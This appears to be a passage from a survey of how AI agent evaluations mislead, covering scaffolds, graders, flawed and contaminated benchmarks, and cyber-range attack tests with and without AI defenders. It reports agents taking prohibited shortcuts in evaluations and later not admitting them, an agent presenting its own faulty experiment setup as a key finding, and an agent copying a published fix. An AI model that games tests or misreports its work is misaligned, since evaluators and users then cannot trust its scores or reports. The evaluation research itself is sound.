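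A high consistency score is weak evidence that an agent is useful. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a success rate of 60.3% and an outcome consistency of 0.80. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 20.5% and 0.76 for that older model, which is nearly as consistent because it reliably fails. Combining the two numbers is more informative because it gives an estimate of how often two attempts at the same task would both succeed. If p is the chance of success on a task, this is the average of p², which equals the average of p minus a quarter of the difference between 1 and the consistency score. The estimate is a little over half the time for GPT-5.2 and less than one time in six for Claude 3 Haiku.

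The Princeton team concludes that two years of rising accuracy have brought only small gains in reliability. But its overall reliability index also measures whether agents take the same route and use the same resources each time, which a customer might not care about. The tracker's results for outcomes alone are more encouraging. The four most accurate agents, with success rates of 75% to 80%, have consistency scores of 0.81 to 0.87, while none of the other 11 scores above 0.80. Some of this difference follows mathematically from higher accuracy, because an agent that succeeds on nearly every task has fewer tasks on which its results can vary.

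Inconsistency would matter less if agents could tell when they had probably failed. The team asked each agent how confident it was after every task, then measured how often it rated a success higher than a failure. The tracker's figures range from 54% to 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Better scaffolds and larger budgets

Elicitation is the effort that testers put into prompts, tools, scaffold and computing budget to bring out what a model can do. If they put in too little, the score understates the model's ability. In ShellBench, Koc and colleagues measured the size of this effect by running the same models on the same tasks in five scaffolds and, for most models, at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

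| Model | Lowest effort | Highest effort | Worst scaffold | Best scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 50.5% | 66.4% | 56.6% (Claude Code) | 60.6% (Pi, Hermes) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.4% | 63.0% | 53.2% (Claude Code) | 64.7% (Hermes) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60.4% | 56.3% | 54.1% (Claude Code) | 63.7% (Codex) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29.8% | 48.9% | 35.9% (Pi) | 41.9% (Claude Code) |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 25.1% | 33.1% | 19.6% (Codex) | 35.4% (Claude Code) |

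The effort columns average over the scaffolds, and the scaffold columns average over the effort levels. Of the 19 models, 18 scored higher at their highest effort than at their lowest. Gemini 4 Carbon was the exception, and most of its decline came from one scaffold, Pi, where its score fell from 61.3% to 46.0%. In the other four scaffolds, its score fell by about one point on average. In Pi, 13.7% of Gemini's attempts failed every criterion, which may mean that the agent delivered nothing. The scaffold may therefore have caused most of the decline, rather than the extra reasoning.

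No scaffold was best for every model. Claude Code was the worst for GPT-6.1 Sol and the best for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, and the five scaffolds' averages over 18 models were within three points of each other. So a developer can't assume that the best scaffold for one model is the best for another. The scaffolds differ in their prompts, tools and software, and the experiment doesn't show which of these caused the differences in results.

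Changing effort and scaffold together raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score from 48.7% (Codex, lowest effort) to 70.0% (Pi, highest effort). The second figure is probably a little too high, because it is the best of 15 combinations and so partly reflects luck. Even so, the 21-point difference is more than twice the loss that Hua and Lian measured from clutter.

Faults in a scaffold can lower and raise scores at the same time. While checking the scaffold it had used for GAIA, the Princeton team found that agents had failed every task with an Excel file because a software component was missing. The same scaffold had given agents access to a file containing the correct answers. Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench jumped with a new scaffold and corrected grading. Princeton University's *HAL*, a leaderboard for agents, attributes a drastic improvement to the scaffold but doesn't give separate figures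 for the two changes.

Underestimating a dangerous ability is a more serious error than overestimating it, because an attacker may put more work into an agent than its testers did. Wei and colleagues found in 2025 that even a modest computing budget could improve an agent's offensive hacking performance by more than 40% over its starting level. A test score therefore shows the least an agent can do under the test's conditions, and a low score from a quick test is weak evidence that it can't carry out an attack.

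Better feedback can raise success too. In Zhu, Wang and colleagues' simulated errands, agents finished far more runs when the tools returned clear responses than when the responses were ambiguous. Software tests should help for the same reason, but WorkWorlds, AgentCE-Bench, ShellBench and the Princeton study did not compare agents' success with and without tests, so they provide no estimate of that gain.

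### How the effects combine

Clutter, decoys, failed tool calls, ambiguous replies and careless wording have each lowered scores in experiments that changed little else. More reasoning and a scaffold that suits the model have usually raised scores. These effects were measured on different agents and tasks, so their sum would not reliably predict a score in live use. It could also understate their combined effect, because failed calls in Yang and colleagues' experiment lowered scores most on tasks that were already long or full of decoys.

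Live environments can also have bot defences, real payments and pages that change during a task, but none of these experiments added one of these features while keeping everything else the same. Hua and Lian kept their company frozen during each run, so no colleague edited a file while the agent was using it. In a simulated network, testers can change one feature at a time by adding active defenders or varying an attacking agent's token budget.

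## Automatic graders compared with expert judgement

For code, the automatic grader is usually a set of tests. Developers from three open-source projects reviewed AI-written changes that had passed such tests and would have merged only about half of them. Other audits have found tests that fail correct work, so automatic grading can also make a score too low.

### How tests grade a code change

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is a bug report or request that a developer has already resolved. According to Brand and Denain's *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025), the agent receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write a change that resolves the problem. A program applies the change and runs two groups of tests that the agent never sees. The first group fails on the old code and should pass after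 the fix. The second group passed before and should still pass, which shows whether the change has broken existing features. The agent succeeds only if every test passes.

A pass shows that the code behaves correctly in the situations the tests cover, but not whether it is readable, follows the project's conventions or comes with documentation. A passing change can also contain new bugs that the tests miss. SWE-bench Verified runs only the tests in the files that the original developer edited, and Brand and Denain cite research in which some passing changes broke other tests in the same project. A project's maintainers, the developers who decide which changes to merge, care about these faults because they have to work with the code afterwards.

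### Working code that nobody could merge

METR's August 2025 *Research Update* graded an agent's work by both automatic tests and expert review. The agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted 18 real tasks from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library, and Hypothesis, a tool for testing Python code. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent passed the original developers' tests in 38% of runs, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff then read 15 of its changes, each for a different task, and found none that the project could merge without substantial further work.

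Four of the 15 changes had passed all the developers' tests. None of the four included adequate tests of its own, three had missing or faulty documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and two had other problems with code quality. One did not implement the core function correctly. Apart from faults in the core function, these problems were about as common in the four passing changes as in the 11 failing ones, so passing the tests did little to predict whether a change had them.

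Four changes are too few to give a reliable rate. Even if half of all passing changes were usable, a sample of four would contain no usable ones about one time in 16. The agent had also done part of the work. METR roughly estimates that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair each passing change, about a third of the time the original developers spent on a whole task. Both projects have higher standards than many others. METR used a basic scaffold and suggests that better prompts and tools could narrow the gap.

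### Which changes maintainers would merge

In March 2026, METR reported a larger study in which four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 tasks. The three projects are among the 12 in SWE-bench Verified. The changes came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The automatic grader had passed 265 of the changes, and METR added 31 failures as a check. The maintainers, who did not know whether a person or a model had written a change, either accepted it or asked for revisions and gave their main reason. METR told them to overlook missing tests because it had not prompted the agents to write proper ones.

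Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%. METR therefore treats 68% as full marks. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The automatic score needs no adjustment, because all the human fixes pass the tests.

On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the automatic score, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic grader.

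The size of the gap depends on the baseline. With 47 human fixes, their true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted score of 50% in the example between 43% and 63%. Even the 54% baseline would leave an average gap of about 16 points. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good changes but never accept bad ones. If they accepted one bad change in ten, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean that only 41% of the changes were good.

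The gap remained when METR allowed for minor faults by counting a change as successful if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human fixes met this standard, but the agents' adjusted scores were still only about half of their automatic ones. Maintainers rejected some changes because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the reported problem.

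The automatic grader passed 61 changes from GPT-5 and 63 from Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the maintainers' reasons for rejection showed that GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker.

The results were less severe than in 2025, when METR's staff found none of the four passing changes usable. Smaller tasks probably helped, since the original fixes changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study. The decision to overlook missing tests can't explain the difference, because every change in the earlier study had at least three kinds of problem and would have been rejected anyway.

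METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can usually revise a change after review. METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the remaining problems. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human fixes, in which case the baseline is too high and the adjusted gap too large. METR adds that the gap makes it slightly less surprising that AI tools slowed experienced developers in an earlier trial.

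All the models in the study are more than a year old, so the results don't reliably show whether the gap has since grown or shrunk. Adjusted acceptance rates rose about 10 points a year more slowly than automatic scores. But when METR included only models that were state of the art on release, the difference shrank to 4 points a year, well within the margin of error.

### Newer coding models

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has built maintainers' standards into a repeatable test, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Their criteria cover requirements that a request leaves unstated. For example, if the request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a related part of the code, the agent should fix both.

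A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Other changes earn a weighted score for the criteria they meet, so the final percentage is not the share of changes a maintainer would merge. The standard is also stricter than ordinary practice. Cognition often found overlooked cases in the code the projects had merged, and in 80% of tasks the reference solution differs from that code. At launch in October, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 45.5%.

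The results show differences between models that had looked almost equal. The table combines these results with scores from Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), which announced the company's coding model, a further-trained version of Kimi K3.

| Model | DeepSWE 1.1 | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 53.3% | 42.8% | 57.9% |
| SWE-2 | 73.0% | 50.0% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
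| Kimi K3 | 68.5% | 44.2% | 17.7% | 21.5% |

GPT-6 Astra and SWE-2 are about one point apart on DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, and 19 points apart on FrontierCode 2.0. Expert criteria alone can't explain the difference, because maintainers also wrote the criteria for FrontierCode 1.1, where the models were only three points apart. On Terminal-Bench 4, which gives the agent a full specification and grades the result with a program, they were 31 points apart. Harder tasks therefore probably explain much of the gap. In FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solutions change 89% more lines than in version 1.1, and the tasks have 43% more blocking criteria.

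Cognition has a commercial interest in these rankings, although its own model did badly. The research group Epoch AI gave the previous version the verdict "Not enough info" in its review *FrontierCode 1.1*.

### Office work and freelance projects

Most kinds of work, unlike code, don't come with tests, so someone usually has to judge a chart or a research plan. Epoch AI's staff have graded six models on tasks from the organization's own work, using the standard it applies to employees. The October round had 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

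Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 65% still means a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A grader that checked only whether the experiment had run and produced a report could have passed this work, but a researcher who relied on the report would have drawn a false conclusion.

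Models can do some of Epoch's work to the required standard. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models can do lowers the average score, so the score understates how much of Epoch's work AI can handle.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in November. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached contractor level in analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on that index.

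A tie on an index can also hide differences that automatic graders detect. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the overall index but three points behind on software engineering. The two models had the same average on Epoch's October tasks. Expert grading therefore doesn't always separate models that score alike, and when it does, the difference may come as much from the kind of work as from how people judge it.

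The Remote Labor Index applies a client's standard to a wider range of work. It contains 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to The Decoder, the projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

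When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent's automation rate was 2.5%, or six projects. In July 2026, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. The top rate rose more than sixfold, but the best agent still fell short on about five projects in six. Developers have since released stronger models, so the current rate is probably higher.

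These projects have no automatic score, so the index can't show how far a grader would have overstated success. However, the causes of failure reported at launch suggest what a simple program could have detected. Scale AI, which helped develop the index, found that 35.7% of failed submissions included incomplete or malformed work, such as cut-off videos, missing source files or empty folders. Software can find most of those faults. A larger share, 45.6%, was not of professional quality, which is much harder to check automatically.

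### Tests that reject correct code

METR's maintainers mostly found faults that the tests had missed. OpenAI looked for the opposite error, tests that reject correct solutions, and found that it was common too. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% of the problems had flaws serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible even for a very capable model or person.

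In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for unrequested features. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. Models often fixed the described bug and failed because of the other two.

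The flawed problems make up about 16% of the full benchmark, and OpenAI did not audit the remaining 362. Brand and Denain had examined 40 problems that the five best agents failed to solve, and estimated in 2025 that only 5% to 10% of all the problems were flawed.

This seems to conflict with METR's check on failed changes, in which the tests had rejected a valid change on only one of 27 problems. But OpenAI selected problems that a strong model kept failing, which are the most likely to have flawed tests. METR's agents also failed many problems with sound tests because their code was wrong. Still, with only 27 problems checked, the true rate of wrongful rejection could be as high as 19%, which would reduce METR's 24-point gap to about 12 points.

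OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly flawed. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, and a separate team of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

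Tests that are too strict lower scores by rejecting correct work, while tests with low coverage raise them by accepting incomplete work. The engineers identified low coverage as the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks, and the AI agents did so in 4.1%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of all tasks must pass at least a third of the broken ones. It may have benefited from weak tests, guessed an unstated requirement or already known the original solution.

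### Solutions in the training data

SWE-bench Verified's problems and their solutions are public, so developers may have included them in their models' training data. Such contamination raises a model's score without making the model better at new problems.

OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorized the problems or their solutions. It gave GPT-5 the details of each problem and up to 15 turns to prompt the model being tested. All three models could reproduce either the original fix or specific wording from the problem description on some tasks. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash was given only a problem's identifier and asked for its text and solution, and it repeated details of both word for word.

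Contamination can also help a model pass a flawed test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of the software. If memorization explained all 31 successes, it would have added about six points to the score on the full benchmark.

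Strict tests lower a score and remembered solutions raise it, so the two errors can partly cancel out. OpenAI did not estimate the net effect. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. METR's comparison with maintainers' judgements used public tasks from this benchmark, so its agents may also have remembered some fixes. If so, both the automatic scores and the maintainers' acceptance rates could be higher than they would be on a private codebase.

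An agent with internet access can look up a solution it hasn't memorized. In METR's 2025 study, the agent found the original developer's fix on GitHub in several runs. METR excluded these runs, which it could identify only because its staff checked them by hand.

### Prohibited shortcuts

Looking up the answer is one of several ways an agent can pass a test without showing the ability it is meant to measure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied such behaviour in its cybersecurity tests, where an agent has to find a hidden string of characters by solving a security problem. An agent that finds the string may have broken the rules to do so. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), every model examined attempted a prohibited shortcut in some runs without being prompted to. AISI counts any out-of-scope or forbidden action as cheating, whether or not the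 model intended to deceive.

An attempted shortcut raises the score only if it works and nobody notices. AISI's staff review the records of runs by hand before publishing results, and to the best of their knowledge, none of their published scores includes a successful shortcut. The size of the potential error is therefore unknown and probably varies between models. The rate of attempts did not consistently rise or fall with model capability, which AISI attributes to differences in training.

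When AISI asked models about their attempts to take shortcuts, the models did not reliably acknowledge the attempts and described them as wrong less than half of the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the shortcuts either. AISI used another AI model to search for attempts, and it may have missed some, so the reported rates are minimums.

Reviewing runs takes time, and it can leave an evaluator without a usable score. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator that finds runs with shortcuts must also decide how to count them. Counting them as successes makes the score too high, but counting them all as failures may make it too low, because the agent might have solved some of those tasks by permitted means if no shortcut had been available.

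## Simulated network attacks with and without defenders

A cyber range is a simulated computer network where testers can let an agent attempt a whole attack without harming anyone. In April 2026, the strongest model solved most isolated security tasks but completed a full attack on a weakly defended range in only three of ten attempts. By December, two newer models were breaking into a hardened range in every completed run. AI defenders have stopped an older model completely on some networks and hardly hindered it on others. None of these tests put the newest models up against defenders who responded to the attack.

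### From single tasks to a 32-step attack

AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on both isolated tasks and whole attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The isolated tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent has to find a hidden string of text called a flag. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

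The whole attack, run in a range called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from a first survey of a company's network to complete control of it. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. The agent starts with access to the network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all 10, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

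The 73% success rate on expert tasks was far higher than the 30% completion rate on the whole attack. Multiplying 0.73 over 32 steps gives a completion rate of less than one in 20,000, which is far too low. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a 30% completion rate would imply about 96% success on each. The steps were probably easier than the expert tasks, and the agent probably recovered from some of its errors.

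OpenAI's GPT-5.5 provides a closer comparison. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it solved five of the six longest isolated tasks in every attempt, and did the same with the sixth once AISI lifted a limit on computing. AISI estimates that each of these tasks would take an expert more than eight hours. However, GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in only 3 of 10 attempts. The range takes a person about twice as long as those tasks, but at a constant failure rate, doubling the length would not reduce near-certain success to 30%. A more likely reason for the drop is that the isolated tasks are self-contained, while the range requires an agent to use what it learns on one machine to reach the next.

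The same report covers a later version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The earlier version finished it in 3 of 10, but with so few attempts the difference could easily be chance. The later version was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control equipment, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. In April, Mythos Preview had got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, and AISI pointed out that this didn't show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. An agent that fails early in a range never attempts the later steps, so the result doesn't measure its skill at them.

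### More computing, more steps

AISI gave agents in its ranges up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Recent models kept completing more steps as their budgets grew, and AISI expected further gains beyond that limit. Newer models benefited most from larger budgets, so a small budget both lowers scores and hides part of the difference between model generations.

On its isolated tasks, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold so that it can compare them over time. It acknowledges that this understates what they can do. Without the token limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them. Even with the limit, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of task models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded that trend.

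By contrast, the missing defences make the results overstate how well agents would do against defended networks. AISI warned in its April report that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that agents were not penalised for actions that would set off security alerts. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

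### The same networks with and without AI defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) measured the effect of defenders by running the same attacking agent, Claude Opus 4.6, on the same networks with and without one. Without a defender, the agent's results ranged from capturing 41% of the available flags on a set of eight simulated networks to taking full control of the most realistic ones.

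The team first added defenders to two of those eight networks, one with 6 machines and one with 30, and gave the attacker 60 minutes. The defenders were AI agents too, and the team placed them in three ways:

- one agent on a single machine that looked important to an attacker's route
- a separate agent on every machine, with no coordination between them
- one central agent with administrative control of every machine

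It tested each arrangement with two defending models, Opus 4.6 and the smaller alias2-mini. On the larger network, it also tested three positions for the single-machine defender.

| Defence | Flags captured, 6 machines | Flags captured, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| An agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One central agent | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

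Defending one machine achieved little, because the attacker could usually go through another just like it. Covering every machine stopped the attacker completely in all eight combinations of network, defending model and arrangement. That is too consistent to be luck, even though the paper reports only one result for each combination. Covering every machine was also cheap with a central agent, at about $1 to $6 a session, whereas 30 separate agents running Opus 4.6 cost $63.

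A working company might not be able to copy this success. On the larger network, the defenders that stopped the attacker did so by blocking network traffic so thoroughly that every server became unreachable. The test counted only captured flags, so the outage didn't count against the defenders, but a shop that cut off its own website would lose customers. The defenders were also faster than the attacker, completing their first round of protective changes within 3 to 15 minutes, while the unopposed attacker needed 22 to 29 minutes to capture its first flag.

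The paper's percentages overstate how well the weaker defences worked. For one position on the larger network, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues list a defensive success rate of 33%, although the attacker captured 20 flags, as many as it did unopposed. The calculation counts ten flags as defended that the attacker had never reached.

### Longer attacks on two larger networks

The team then used two exercises from CYBER RANGES, a company that runs training for armed forces, governments and businesses. One simulates a technology company with about 20 machines, and the other a healthcare provider and a government agency with about 15 machines between them. Success here meant taking full control of a machine.

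The defender had considerable advantages. It received a map of the network, administrative passwords and access to the monitoring system, and it started 30 minutes before the attacker, which had to discover the network for itself. The head start is partly realistic, since companies set up their defences in advance, but few security teams can spend the half-hour before an attack solely on preparing for it.

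| Network | Defender | Length of run | Machines taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company | None | 5 h 4 min | 6 of 13 |
| Technology company | None | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Technology company | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| Technology company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Healthcare and government | None | 4 h 10 min | 3 of 15 |
| Healthcare and government | None | 11 h 24 min | 8 of 15 |
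| Healthcare and government | None | 10 h 5 min | 3 of 15 |
| Healthcare and government | None | 22 h 18 min | 16, including some outside the original 15 |
| Healthcare and government | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
| Healthcare and government | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

At the technology company, the Opus defender delayed the attacker but didn't stop it. It changed passwords across the network and blocked thousands of login attempts, but left its own monitoring tools badly protected, which the attacker exploited. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that the defender tripled the time the attack took and reduced machines lost by 45%, from 11 to 6. Those figures compare the defended run with the attacker's better run of two without a defender. In the other, the attacker also took six machines, although crashes on some workstations had held it back. With only one defended run,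 and two undefended runs that differed so much, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

The smaller defender noticed the attacker sooner, after about 20 minutes instead of two hours, yet it lost as many machines as an undefended network. Early detection didn't help because the defender worked on the wrong systems and, four hours in, locked itself out.

On the healthcare and government network, the attacker went from taking every machine to taking none once defenders were added, but the runs are hard to compare. The attacker needed about 48 hours in total to take the undefended network, while the team ended the defended runs after five to seven hours because the attacker had stopped making progress. The fairest comparison is with the first undefended run, in which the attacker took three machines in about four hours. A fall from three to zero, in one run each, is much weaker evidence than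 a fall from 16 to zero.

The alias2-mini defender placed its protective rules on its own machine, watched the wrong part of the network and never detected the attacker, yet the attacker took nothing. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute this mainly to protections already in place, such as strong passwords and limits on login attempts. The same protections may account for part of the Opus defender's success. But there is direct evidence that Opus responded well, since it detected the attacker after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later.

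The paper's abstract gives a range of 0% to 55% for attackers' success against defenders, but attackers exceeded that range against the less effective defences. The attacker captured 67% of the flags against a single defender on the smallest network, and took 11 of 13 machines against alias2-mini at the technology company.

Most of the team works for Alias Robotics, which develops both the attacker's scaffold and alias2-mini, and several others work for CYBER RANGES. Both companies could profit if customers believed that undefended ranges are out of date and that AI can defend networks, but the paper declares no competing interests. It reports the defenders' failures in detail and acknowledges that single runs are not enough to measure such variable agents. It also notes that the attacker was noisy even when told to be stealthy, so the results probably overestimate how easily defenders would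 detect a careful one.

### When the network mattered more than the defender

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from an overlapping team, again used Opus 4.6 as the attacker. It instructed the model to imitate five known hacking groups and set it against AI defenders on a company network and a military one from CYBER RANGES. Each of the 20 runs lasted about six hours. The attacker succeeded in all ten runs on the company network, compromising between 2 and 12 machines. It won none of the ten on the military network, all of which ended in a successful defence or a stalemate.

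The network determined which side won, whichever model defended it and whichever hacking group attacked. With ten runs on each network, the difference can't reasonably be chance. But every run had a defender, so the experiment doesn't show how much the defenders contributed. The time limit may also have helped them. Balassone and colleagues note that an unopposed attacker had needed about 48 hours to take over a military range but only four for a company one. They argue that longer sessions would not have changed the outcomes, because the attackers on the military network had run out of new approaches and were repeating earlier ones. However, an attacker with a better model might have kept finding new approaches.

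A single success rate "against defenders" is therefore almost meaningless to a tester. It would be 100% on one of these networks and 0% on the other, and neither figure, nor their average of 50%, would predict the result on a third network.

### Variable results and triggered alarms

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared more models on a wider set of targets in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*. Their benchmark has 15 real web applications with 110 known vulnerabilities, and eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. The Fudan University team tested six combinations of model and scaffold three times each. GPT-5.5 in Codex did best, with an average success rate of 16.1% on the web applications and 31.7% on the networks.

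Results differed considerably between attempts. GPT-5.5 found 31 of the 110 vulnerabilities in the web applications over three attempts, but only 17 of them more than once. On the networks, its success rate was 31.7%, or 43.9% if one success in three attempts was enough, as it might be for an attacker.

Testers who ran each model only once could easily have misjudged some of them:

| Model | Network tasks solved, first attempt | Average of three attempts | Solved at least once |
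|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.2% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 19.5% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.8% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.1% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 12.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

Kimi-2.6's first-attempt score was more than twice its average. Claude Opus 4.7 tied for fourth on first attempts but ranked second on average. Claude's figures exclude 12 attempts in which it refused to attack for safety reasons.

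Finding the way in was a large part of the difficulty. When the team told GPT-5.5 which web application pages were vulnerable and what kind of weakness each had, its success rate rose from 16.1% to 33.0%. On the networks, detailed hints raised it from 31.7% to 46.3%. A component test that points an agent at a known weakness leaves out this search. The networks also contained 113 machines outside any intended route, and agents wasted many steps on them, much as they did on the clutter in Hua and Lian's simulated company.

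Some of the networks had defences, including antivirus software, decoy systems that raise an alarm when someone accesses them, and an AI defender that reacted to suspicious activity. Agents sometimes recovered after antivirus software removed their tools, so automatic blocking didn't always end an attack. But the agents also repeatedly set off decoys and triggered warnings in the logs. If a security team had acted on those warnings, some attacks that counted as successes might have failed.

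The benchmark can't show how many, because the defended networks differ from the others in layout and difficulty, and Liu and colleagues did not run the same network with its defences switched off. The two-hour limit on each attempt may also have lowered scores. GLM-5.1 used 111 minutes on average, so the limit probably cut off many of its attempts. The models were also from earlier in 2026, and all of them had far less time than the agents that attempted AISI's next range.

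### Zero Energy

AISI itself published the strongest evidence against the view that undefended ranges overstate what agents can do. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported results from AISI's hardest range so far. In earlier ranges, the designers planted a weakness at each stage for the agent to find, but in Zero Energy they tried to secure the network and planted no route through it.

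Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the US security company SpecterOps helped build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection software, which monitors individual machines for malicious activity and can block it. The agent started with a connection to the network but no account on it. AISI told it to gain administrative control of the research section and gave it no further guidance.

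GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer". The five hours in that headline is well below GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, which took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

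In April, the best model solved most isolated tasks but usually failed to complete an attack. The newer models completed the attack in every attempt, on a harder network. They had to devise their own methods, and they tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. A prediction in April that accumulating errors would keep long attacks unreliable would have been wrong within eight months.

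The token budget also affected the results. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. AISI's 2.5-million-token limit for isolated tasks would have stopped that run after about 3% of those tokens, and the model would have looked harmless.

### How far Zero Energy's results extend

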